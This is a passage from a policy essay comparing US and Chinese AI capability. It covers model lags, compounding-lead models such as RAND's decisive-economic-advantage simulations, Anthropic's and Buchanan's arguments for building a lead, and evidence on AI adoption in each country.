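Finally, all these estimates compare open-weight models with public closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. A Chinese company may keep its best model closed, in which case the gap is smaller than estimated. American companies also have unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own data show an internal model ahead of its public ones in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for public models on general tests, but it understates how far China is behind in cybersecurity.

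### What a month is worth

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap that a lag of a given number of months represents. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and counts a length as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time on tasks that long. Most of the tasks involve software.

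If both sides' models double the length of task they can manage every 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead can manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can (2^(3/3.6)), and a leader seven months ahead about 3.8 times as long. The best public models in METR's tests could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a follower three months behind would manage about 15 hours, and one seven months behind about 7 hours.

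The same lag means a smaller gap when progress is slower. If the doubling time were seven months, a three-month lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of only about 1.35. Mowshowitz made this point when he wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models "but the months are denser now".

A follower can shorten its lag, measured in months, and still fall further behind in capability. Suppose the lag falls from six months to four, while the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete falls from seven months to 3.6. The leader's models could then handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower's, up from about 1.8 times. Sullivan didn't specify whether he wanted to enlarge the lead in time or in capability.

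The calculation assumes that both sides follow the same path at the same speed, so that in three months the follower will be where the leader is now. The evidence for that is mixed. A model that is three months behind on a general index but seven months behind in cybersecurity hasn't followed quite the same path as the leader. The speeds may differ too. By Mozilla's estimate in Tom's Hardware, the task length of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If those rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in roughly a year. But METR's estimate is 3.6 months, and if that is the true rate for closed models, open-weight models are slowly falling further behind. The two estimates cover different data, so neither outcome is a safe forecast.

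The usefulness of a model that can handle longer tasks depends on what it is used for. Being able to work alone for 27 hours instead of 15 could matter a great deal to a company that wants to automate research, but a company that needs software to read invoices gains little from it.

### The same scores with two winners

Suppose analysts overcame all these difficulties and scored both countries out of 100, giving the United States 80 for research, 95 for models and 60 for industrial deployment, meaning how far its industries use AI. Suppose they gave China 85, 85 and 80. To rank the countries, the analysts would still have to decide how much each score counts.

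With weights of 0.2 for research, 0.6 for models and 0.2 for deployment, the United States leads China by 85 (16 + 57 + 12) to 84 (17 + 51 + 16). If the weight on models falls to 0.3 and the weight on deployment rises to 0.5, China leads by 82.5 to 74.5, even though nothing about either country has changed. With research held at 0.2, the United States leads only if models count for more than about 0.57 of the total.

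Even before that, the analysts must choose how to turn a lag of 93 days, or a 23-fold difference in investment, into points out of 100, and no method is neutral. In the first ranking, overrating American models by two points would put the wrong country on top.

Which country is ahead depends on the purpose of the comparison. An official who wants American companies to make the next scientific breakthrough has good reason to give models the most weight, while one who cares about factory output should give the most weight to deployment.

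Other purposes, such as protecting American computers, require knowing what a model can do rather than where it ranks. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Yet Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

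The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) calls the United States competitive if it "performs as well as or better than other nations toward a specified outcome". Analysts first choose the outcome, such as higher productivity or influence over global standards, and then pick indicators for it. The experts GAO surveyed overwhelmingly ranked research as the most important factor for developing AI, but their votes on deployment were spread much more evenly across five factors.

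### The Atlantic Council's scorecard

In June 2026, the AI commission of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommended a national AI scorecard with indicators under seven headings: public trust, innovation, talent, governance, supply chain, energy, and allies and partners. The commission included executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and other technology companies.

The commission rightly argues that policymakers spend too much time on benchmark scores, which don't show how a model performs in use or whether important industries have adopted it. The useful data are scattered among agencies that use different definitions. The Atlantic Council also wants to separate early warnings, such as longer waits to connect a data centre to the grid, from later results, such as productivity gains. GAO similarly distinguishes the causes of an outcome from signs of progress towards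 it.

The commission chose its indicators to match the six policy areas it had studied and added public trust across all of them, whereas GAO starts from an outcome. Its stated aim is "sustained US leadership", the term that needs a definition. The seven headings in the text are unweighted.

The Atlantic Council hints at two ways to combine the scores. It calls innovation and integration (its word for putting AI to use) "equal priorities". If that means models and deployment should have equal weight, China wins the imaginary contest by 82.5 to 77.5. But the commission also believes that weakness in one area limits progress in the others. On that view, excellent models can't make up for poor deployment, so each country should be judged by its lowest score rather than its average. China then wins by 80 to 60, and the United States gets little credit for having the best models.

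The scorecard could still help track American progress, since a government can watch seven trends without adding them up. It would be less useful for judging leadership, which requires the same figures for competitors. The commission suggests extending the scorecard to allies and partners, but unless it also includes matching data on China, it could show the United States improving on every indicator even as the country falls behind.

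It also would not settle the kind of trade-off that Carchidi and Soliman left open. Longer safety testing before a model's release, for example, might raise public trust but shorten the American lead in frontier models.

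## When a lead in frontier models would become lasting superiority

A country that leads on a scorecard now may be behind two years later. AI supremacy would be more than a temporary rank if it meant a lead that rivals could no longer undo. Under this definition, a three-month lead in frontier models could be the start of supremacy or mean almost nothing, depending on whether the lead grows and what the United States could do with it before rivals caught up.

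### Strategic and economic advantage

The most extreme kind of lasting lead is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technological lead that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition. The holder could overrule every rival but might choose not to.

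In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) proposed an economic counterpart. A state has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead in AI keeps reinforcing itself through the economy, so that incomes continue to diverge and no policy realistically available to the follower can restore the balance within the relevant period.

A state could have either advantage without the other. One that could disable every rival's armed forces within a week would have a decisive strategic advantage, even if its economy were no larger than theirs. A state whose economy grew far faster than China's for 20 years might have a decisive economic advantage and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed China to do anything. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance.

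### From faster research to an advantage rivals cannot offset

The usual argument for a lasting lead begins with AI that speeds up AI research. A developer uses its best model to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret results. This helps it build a better model sooner, and the new model then does the same work even faster. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion if it becomes runaway. For that to happen, AI has to speed up the whole research process. If it only writes code faster, researchers will still spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. The improvements also have to keep coming as the easy ones run out.

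Faster research does not by itself lengthen the lead in time. Suppose Chinese models are three months behind American ones and speed up Chinese research exactly as much as American models sped up American research three months earlier. Research accelerates in both countries and the difference in capability grows, but the lag is still three months. To lengthen the lag, the United States would need something that China doesn't get three months later, such as more chips for experiments, better models that it keeps for its own use, or methods that stay secret.

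The leader then has to turn better models into power that its rival cannot counter. It might become able to break into the rival's networks at will, or build an economy several times as productive. This takes time, because armies have to change how they fight and companies have to build factories. Meanwhile the rival can strengthen its defences or sabotage the leader's data centres.

For the advantage to last, the leader must also stop the follower from reaching the same capability soon afterwards. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly. The lead therefore has to last longer than it takes to turn a new capability into power. If equipping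 an army with a new kind of AI takes a year, a three-month lead in the underlying model will be over before the army can use the AI.

### A simple model of the lead

Two opposing rates decide whether a lead grows. Let G be the lead in months, r the yearly rate at which being ahead widens it, and c the yearly rate at which imitation closes it. If both rates stay constant, the lead after t years is

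G(t) = G₀·e^((r−c)t)

where G₀ is the lead at the start. Take a lead of six months. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.8, about 3.3 months of it are left after two years. If the rates swap places, it grows to about 10.9 months. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate.

The size of the starting lead doesn't affect whether the lead grows or shrinks. After two years, a country that starts 12 months ahead under the unfavourable rates is 6.6 months ahead, while one that starts six months ahead under the favourable rates is 10.9 months ahead. A government that wants a lasting lead should therefore worry more about the rates than about this year's gap.

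The formula oversimplifies how a lead changes. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so c may rise as the gap widens. If a spy stole a frontier model's weights, most of the lead would vanish in a day. A lead measured in months also can't grow by more than one month per month, and it grows that fast only if the follower makes no progress.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma applied similar reasoning to whole economies. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and he assumes that AI can do any work a person can. He tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their technology (T), in how widely they deploy AI (D) and in hardware (H). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

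- Technology: dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β·min(D, H)
- Deployment: dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ·max(D − H, 0)
- Hardware: dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. λ₁ corresponds to r − c. It is positive if a lead in technology makes itself grow, and negative if imitation shrinks it. λ₂ and λ₃ are always negative, so leads in deployment and hardware shrink if nothing sustains them.

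The remaining letters represent the effects of one gap on another. The leader learns how to improve AI by running it at scale (β), and better AI is easier to deploy (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ, where Y is the income gap), while a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

Dominance can arise in two ways. In the frontier-driven route, λ₁ is positive because better AI produces better AI, and the gap widens whatever happens elsewhere in the economy. In the accumulation-driven route, the technology leaks to the follower, but the links between the gaps are strong enough to outweigh the leak.

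In one accumulation loop, the development flywheel, leads in deployment and technology add to each other. When hardware is plentiful, the loop widens the gap if βρ, the product of the strengths of these two effects, is greater than λ₁λ₂, the product of the rates at which the two leads shrink. In Sytsma's example, both leads shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, which alone would halve them every three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the gap widens because βρ is 0.81 and λ₁λ₂ is only 0.04.

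In the other loop, which runs through income and hardware, the leader earns more, buys more chips, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more again. When hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, this loop dominates if βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). In the same case, with μ at 0.1 and λ₃ also at −0.2, βμ is 0.09 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.02, so the condition holds. A chip shortage slows both sides, but it can still protect the leader, which has more money to overcome it.

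Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio in 20 years, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. A leader with 100 times the follower's income that spent a tenth of it on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

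About half the runs (2,024) reached that point. Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows the leader's research. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table combines the study's results with median times from Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

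| | Frontier-driven | Accumulation-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a 100-fold income gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Median time to reach it | About 10 years | About 14.5 years |
| Share that strong denial prevented | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Share that strong containment prevented | 0.8% | 19.3% |

All but two of the 82 accumulation-driven runs depended on the hardware loop. The development flywheel was rarely enough on its own, because hardware shortages soon limited further deployment.

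The length of the head start affected how extreme the outcome was but had little effect on whether the lead lasted. The gap reached 100-fold in 38.8 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow-moving capital, and in 62 percent with a 24-month head start and fast-moving capital. But the share of runs in which the two blocs returned to parity stayed close to 20 percent throughout because, as in the simple formula, the starting lead doesn't determine whether the gap grows or shrinks.

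These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight began with technology that reinforced its own lead, and in his equations every such run diverges. More than three-quarters of those roughly 2,500 runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 others. The headline result therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks λ₁ is to be positive, which the simulations can't determine.

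The upper limit of 0.50 is also fragile. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters for technology as a whole, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.21. There is also a mismatch in how the figure is used. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, but the equations multiply that speed by the size of the gap. The result equals the original speed only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

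Other assumptions in Sytsma's model make the lead more durable than it might be in reality. The parameters stay constant for 20 years, and catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, many of the runaway gaps would level off at a large size. The model also leaves out allies and third countries, and assumes that AI always works as intended. He did test a version in which AI can't fully replace human labour, and found that dominance was still possible.

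The tests of the follower's response are also hard to reconcile with his definition. If strong denial prevents more than nine in ten accumulation-driven outcomes even after a five-fold gap has opened, the follower still had a policy that worked, so the leader's advantage was not yet decisive. However, these tests provide little evidence about American chip controls, because in them the trailing country imposes the restrictions.

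The study is most useful for showing that matching the best model may not be enough to catch up. Sytsma's summary cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. Such a success closes the gap in models but gives the follower no more data centres, and the simulations show how a gap in hardware can reopen the others.

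### Evidence on widening and imitation

The main reason to think that r is rising is that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. METR's tests show that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks, and writing software is a large part of building a model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, also argues that a company with more chips discovers more, because finding better methods takes many experiments. As models take over more of the research, that company should also be able to run more AI researchers. The paper cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

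But r rises only to the extent that the leader keeps the benefit to itself. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own research. If so, they get part of the speed-up almost as soon as the Americans do. Only American companies get the speed-up from their unreleased models, such as OpenAI's internal one, and outsiders can't easily measure that speed-up.

Developers can imitate a leading model in several ways. The oldest is to use published methods, but this has become harder as American companies have become more secretive. Chinese developers are more open, which helps their American competitors as well as each other.

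Distillation means training one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions and tasks. This supplies worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of money and expert labour to make. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who says distillation spares the labs from building their own data pipelines. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies have a commercial reason to complain, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months distillation saves.

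A company can block distillation for a while by withholding its best model from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. This may not hold a competitor back for long. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, while Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is also restricted, scored 83.8 percent. CyberGym covers only one hacking skill, and Noahpinion still judges American models to be better overall. But the result suggests that Chinese developers can approach a capability without open access to the model that had it first.

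Unlike the other channels, theft and open weights transfer a finished model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American labs drastically improved their security (Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*). Open weights make theft unnecessary, since a Chinese company can download Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier. As long as American companies keep releasing models that close to the frontier, China can obtain models that are not much more than six months behind, though it may lack the chips to run them widely.

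The observed lag shows only the difference between r and c. The lag estimates for cybersecurity are inconclusive. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and July 2026, which would mean that imitation was the stronger effect, but Epoch AI's October estimate was at the upper end of AISI's July range. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026) describes a longer decline, from an assumed lead of more than a year to two or three months, despite the export controls.

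China's lag could stay nearly steady whether American progress and Chinese imitation are both fast or both slow. If the US government managed to cut off imitation, the American lead would grow quickly if both rates were fast, but the same measures would achieve little for years if both were slow.

### Anthropic's case for a 12 to 24 month lead

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic in effect assumes that both rates are high. It argues that Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, distillation, and chips they smuggle in or rent abroad. It says the US and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they cut off access to the chips and stopped the distillation.

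The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the favourable one, the restrictions have worked and the lead is still growing, so China will not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and repair their computer systems. American AI spreads around the world, which attracts more allies and talent and strengthens the lead. In the other version, the restrictions are still leaky and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gets more out of its models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

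Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed frontier models, which compete with cheap Chinese models, and a law against distillation would protect that main product. When the paper appeared, the company was also weeks away from filing plans for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson (2026), *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic is also the main source for some of the facts behind it, including the scale of distillation.

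If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models that are 12 months ahead could handle tasks about ten times as long as their rivals could, and models that are 24 months ahead could handle tasks about 100 times as long.

It would also require China to slow down dramatically. If the lag grew from three months in December 2026 to 12 months in December 2028, Chinese models would have covered only 15 months of American progress in two years. For the lag to reach 24 months, they would have to cover just three months of progress, from the American level of September 2026 to that of December 2026. A 12-month lag, the lower end of Anthropic's range, is conceivable if the restrictions work very well. A 24-month lag, the upper end, would require Chinese progress almost to stop. Neither would be possible while American companies kept releasing open-weight models six months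 behind the frontier, and Anthropic's proposals don't mention those models.

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) argues that a breakaway lead is unlikely because China is an aggressive fast follower, a competitor that lets others make advances first and then quickly matches them. Its labs trail by months and spend much less. Anthropic counters that China can follow fast only because the United States lets it, a reasonable hypothesis that tighter enforcement would test. Drexel also relied on researchers' growing doubts about AI that rapidly improves itself, but that part of his case has held up poorly, given how much progress accelerated later in 2026.

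Even a two-year lead might not be long enough for everything Anthropic wants from it. The most convincing use of a lead is fixing security flaws in software. With Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more of these flaws in one month than in all of 2025, so a head start of a few months over foreign hackers is worth having even if the hackers later catch up.

Setting the world's rules takes longer. Drexel points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which many of its builders expected to last, ended within four years. The longest lead Anthropic hopes for is half that. In 1953, after the monopoly had ended, President Eisenhower gave the speech that laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear rules that followed came from bargaining between rivals that both had the bomb.

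One weakness of the comparison is that atomic bombs don't help design better bombs, whereas a leader in AI could use its models to speed up chip design, weapons research and AI research itself. A two-year lead in AI might therefore grow, while the nuclear lead could only shrink. Whether an AI lead would grow depends on whether r is greater than c. Anthropic gives plausible reasons to think r could be greater, but the recent lag does not yet show that it is.

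### Building a lead and spending it on safety

Ben Buchanan advised the Biden White House on AI and helped design its chip controls. He argues instead that the United States should get ahead of China and then use the advantage to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026). In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that the best argument for a lead in computing power is that it "buys us time", but that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time.

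Thorough testing delays a model's release, and a developer with a rival close behind will be tempted to skip it. If the United States were 12 months ahead, its companies could spend three of those months on testing and still be nine months ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a tight race would bring the greatest risks and that every month of lead would matter for safety.

This plan needs a lead at least as long as the delay, but unlike Anthropic's favourable scenario, it doesn't need the lead to last. How much the delay reduces the later lead depends on the same two rates. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and pause for three. If leads grow, with r − c at 0.3, they would be 5.5 months ahead two years later instead of 10.9. If leads fade at the same rate, they would be about 1.6 months ahead instead of 3.3. A pause therefore gives up the most months of lead when a lead could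 become permanent, and a government that believes leads compound will find it hardest to use its lead for a pause.

Many safety measures would shorten the American lead by far less than three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete proposals would weaken the American position by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, starting from a tenfold advantage in compute. If that is roughly right, the United States can adopt ordinary testing and reporting rules without first building a larger lead. But a long pause would use up the present lead completely unless China paused as well.

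A US lead over China also doesn't give any American company a lead over its domestic rivals. Ferguson describes two AI races, one between the superpowers and one among about five American companies. If OpenAI held back a model for three months of tests, it would have to worry about being overtaken by Anthropic and Google long before Moonshot. To use the country's lead for such tests, the government would have to make all the leading American developers slow down together. Buchanan warns against letting AI concentrate too much power in companies or the state (GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*), so he would presumably want limits on how the government did this.

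Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country racing to build a lead accepts more risk during the race and gives its rivals a reason to race too. The United States might then reach the most dangerous stage with hurriedly built systems and no increase in its lead. Buchanan's plan works only if the government can build the lead mainly by slowing China or adding compute, without cutting safety work at home, and can recognise when to change course. Neither he nor Anthropic identifies a measurement officials could use to judge when that is.

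Anthropic and Noahpinion both expect China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. A weaker party sometimes has more reason to accept terms. But Chinese leaders could see a safety agreement as an attempt to keep them in second place, and continue at full speed while the Americans paused. The fast follower is a bigger problem for Buchanan than for Anthropic, because his plan deliberately gives the follower time to catch up.

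Buchanan does not expect the best models to settle the competition. His example is the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to overrun much of Europe in the Second. He fears that the United States could lead in frontier models and still fall behind because its armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt them too slowly. If the Pentagon needs nine months to put a new model to work and China's armed forces need three, a six-month US lead in models would leave both militaries using equivalent models at the same time.

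How long a lead must last to be decisive also depends on the defender. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is driving a dangerous race, and they propose greater resilience as part of an alternative. A country with well-defended networks and spare capacity could survive a period in which its rival had much better AI. A 12-month lead might be only a temporary nuisance to such a country, though it might be decisive against one whose power grid is easy to hack.

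## Advantage from wide use at home and market share abroad

AI supremacy could rest on wide use at home or on market share abroad. A country whose AI models are slightly worse than its rival's can still get more out of AI if far more of its companies use them. If other countries build on its chips and models, it earns money and may gain some power over those countries.

### Ding's argument from earlier technologies

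A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the computer, keeps improving and can be used in a great many industries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that which country invents such a technology matters less than which country spreads it most widely. He thinks that wide use raises productivity across the whole economy, and that decades of faster growth then support military and diplomatic power.

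Wide use of a technology could matter more than having the best version, because a country's overall saving is the share of its work that uses the technology multiplied by the saving on that work. If one country's models cut the cost of a job by 30 percent, but it uses them for only a tenth of its work, it saves 3 percent overall. If a second country has weaker models that cut costs by 20 percent, but uses them for 40 percent of its work, it saves 8 percent.

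One of Ding's historical cases is machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into interchangeable parts. Between about 1870 and 1914, the United States adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry and overtook Britain in productivity, although it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. In 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Ding credits the technical institutes and land-grant colleges that trained many competent engineers, and common standards for parts such as screw threads.

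This history doesn't prove that the wide use of machines caused American growth. The United States also had expensive labour and a huge home market, which could explain both. British manufacturers were free to buy similar machines, but inventing a technology would matter more if one country could keep it to itself, and some American companies now withhold their best AI models. Ding replies that no country monopolised the foundational technologies of earlier industrial revolutions.

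### A national strategy for diffusion

Ding applied the theory to US policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He compared the contest to a marathon, in which each country gradually works AI into its economy, and proposed a national strategy for doing so. People in national security circles, he wrote, instead imagine a sprint to artificial general intelligence, which one country will win within a few years.

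His 2024 essay suggests what such a strategy might contain. He wanted more support for community colleges to train many more people to work with AI, and full funding for the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. He also wanted applied technology centres, where companies could test new techniques, and field services like the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which sends experienced specialists to help businesses modernise. Ding still supports elite research, but complains that more research money has become the standard recommendation for every strategic technology.

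These proposals would help the small factories and clinics that Carchidi and Soliman largely left out, but they would work slowly. Ding said in an interview for the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that electrification lifted American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because companies needed other inventions, such as steam turbines, to benefit from it. A president who adopted his strategy might have little to show for it before leaving office, and no president could announce that the country had won, because the marathon has "no obvious finish line".

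Trump's Action Plan identified slow adoption as a bottleneck, but Ding thinks the administration has damaged the country's ability to spread AI much more than it has helped. He compares its efforts to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death.

### China's plans, factories and robots

Many analysts believe China is ahead in putting AI to use, perhaps by years, as the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests. The Chinese government's AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

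It isn't clear what those percentages measure, according to Minval's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian version of a Foreign Policy article. If they include any phone with an AI assistant, China could meet the target without changing its factories. Later plans are more specific. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, the Harvard researcher says that eight ministries set targets in December 2025 for individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

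In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution spoke to a congressional committee about China's approach to AI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) says that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI widely rather than reach artificial general intelligence. Chinese companies therefore concentrate on making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products such as cars, drones and robots.

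Chan's testimony is more cautious than the people who sometimes cite this kind of evidence as proof that China is winning at adoption. He credits American companies with spreading AI through the US economy, and says that many people regard Tesla and Google's Waymo as the world leaders in autonomous driving. His main evidence that China's strategy is "paying off" is worldwide downloads of Chinese models, which show little about how much Chinese factories use AI.

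Robots are better evidence of industrial use. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51.1 percent the year before, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no modern AI, though a factory that has them may find it easier to add AI.

Humanoid robots do need modern AI, and China makes them in growing numbers. The Chinese company Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 in 2025. But MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, estimates that costs would have to fall by at least half to make the technology commercially viable. Chen adds that robot hands are still clumsy, and that models built mainly around text can't yet judge distance and movement well enough for a complex production line. He thinks solving these problems could take five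 to ten years.

A RAND comparison of 1,181 AI developers also supports the idea that the two countries specialise. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers concentrate more on robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy, and American ones on software, health care, science and cybersecurity. The comparison covers what these companies offer but doesn't show how many customers use it.

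### American software and cloud services

In November 2026 an article in Foreign Affairs argued that the United States leads in adoption too. Its main argument is that companies usually get AI through software they already have, and American companies have much more of it. They use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese companies do, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. A firm that keeps its customer records in a cloud program can start using AI when the supplier adds it, while a firm with paper files has to digitise them first.

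After DeepSeek released its model in early 2025, news reports described Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments rushing to adopt it. Analysts later found that many of them had bought stand-alone machines with the model preinstalled and had not connected it to their other software. Some small hospitals had no system for collecting the data the model needed. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, which has made it easier for hospitals to use AI for treatment advice, risk prediction and billing.

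The article also argues that central planning may not help. The AI Plus policy lists "global cooperation" among its priorities, and local officials who follow it closely might spend money on that vague goal instead of health care, where AI already works. State support can also sustain products that few other companies would choose to buy.

These are good reasons to distrust stories about instant adoption in China, but they are mostly reasons to expect slow adoption, and some of the figures are old. The article's cloud ranking dates from 2022, and its comparison of joint research by companies and universities covers 2015 to 2019. The gap in training may also be narrowing. In 2024 Ding counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and 29 Chinese ones. The Foreign Affairs article, using data from 2023 and 2024, gives 150 and 38.

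Sales figures exaggerate the American lead in use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earn more than $86 billion in cloud revenue each quarter, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei together earn less than $8 billion, according to The Wire China's *The Sino-U.S. AI Race* (2026). But *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) points out that a dollar buys far more AI in China. ByteDance, for instance, cut the price of its Doubao chatbot to 99 percent below ChatGPT's.

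### Comparing the numbers

Surveys count users directly, but their results often differ. The table combines figures from China Innovation Watch with two surveys in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of generative AI | Late 2025 | 42.8% of the population | 54.6% of working-age adults |
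| Use of AI at working age (Microsoft) | November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Number of users implied by Microsoft's estimate | November 2025 | 150.4 million | 57.9 million |
| Use of AI (McKinsey) | March 2025 | 56% in Greater China | 57% in North America |

One survey found that 54.6 percent of working-age Americans used AI, while Microsoft's figure for the same month was 26.3 percent. Because the counting method can double the result, a ten-point gap between countries means little unless both were measured the same way. The figures in the first row cover different populations, since the Chinese figure includes children and the elderly. China is also catching up quickly. *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the country's official count passed 700 million users, or more than half the population, by the end of June 2026.

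The United States probably still has a higher rate of AI use per person, but by Microsoft's figures China has about 2.6 times as many users. Anyone who defines AI supremacy as the widest use has to choose between the share of people using AI and the total number of users. Ranking by share alone can put small countries near the top. The Scaffold's *24th place* reports that Singapore ranks second in the world, with 60.9 percent of people using AI, though it is not considered an AI superpower. Ranking by total users alone would favour China simply because it has more people.

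Neither count measures how much the use is worth. Of China's 700 million users, 76 percent ask AI to answer questions, which doesn't necessarily change how a company works. In June 2026 a Chinese media company claimed that short dramas and video accounted for 55 percent of the country's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of data that models process. *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* (Qian, 2026) recounts that ByteDance disputed this and said video generation took only about 10 percent of its own computing capacity. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show whether video or text was more useful, because a video takes many more tokens than a page of text.

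Companies in both countries have yet to see large gains from AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, found that about 70 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI, but that the effects on productivity were small. In Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026), almost half the companies in a survey of 205 executives in China reported lower returns than they had expected. The evidence favours the United States in office software and China in industrial robots, but it doesn't show which country gains more from AI overall.

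### AI that does the work of adoption

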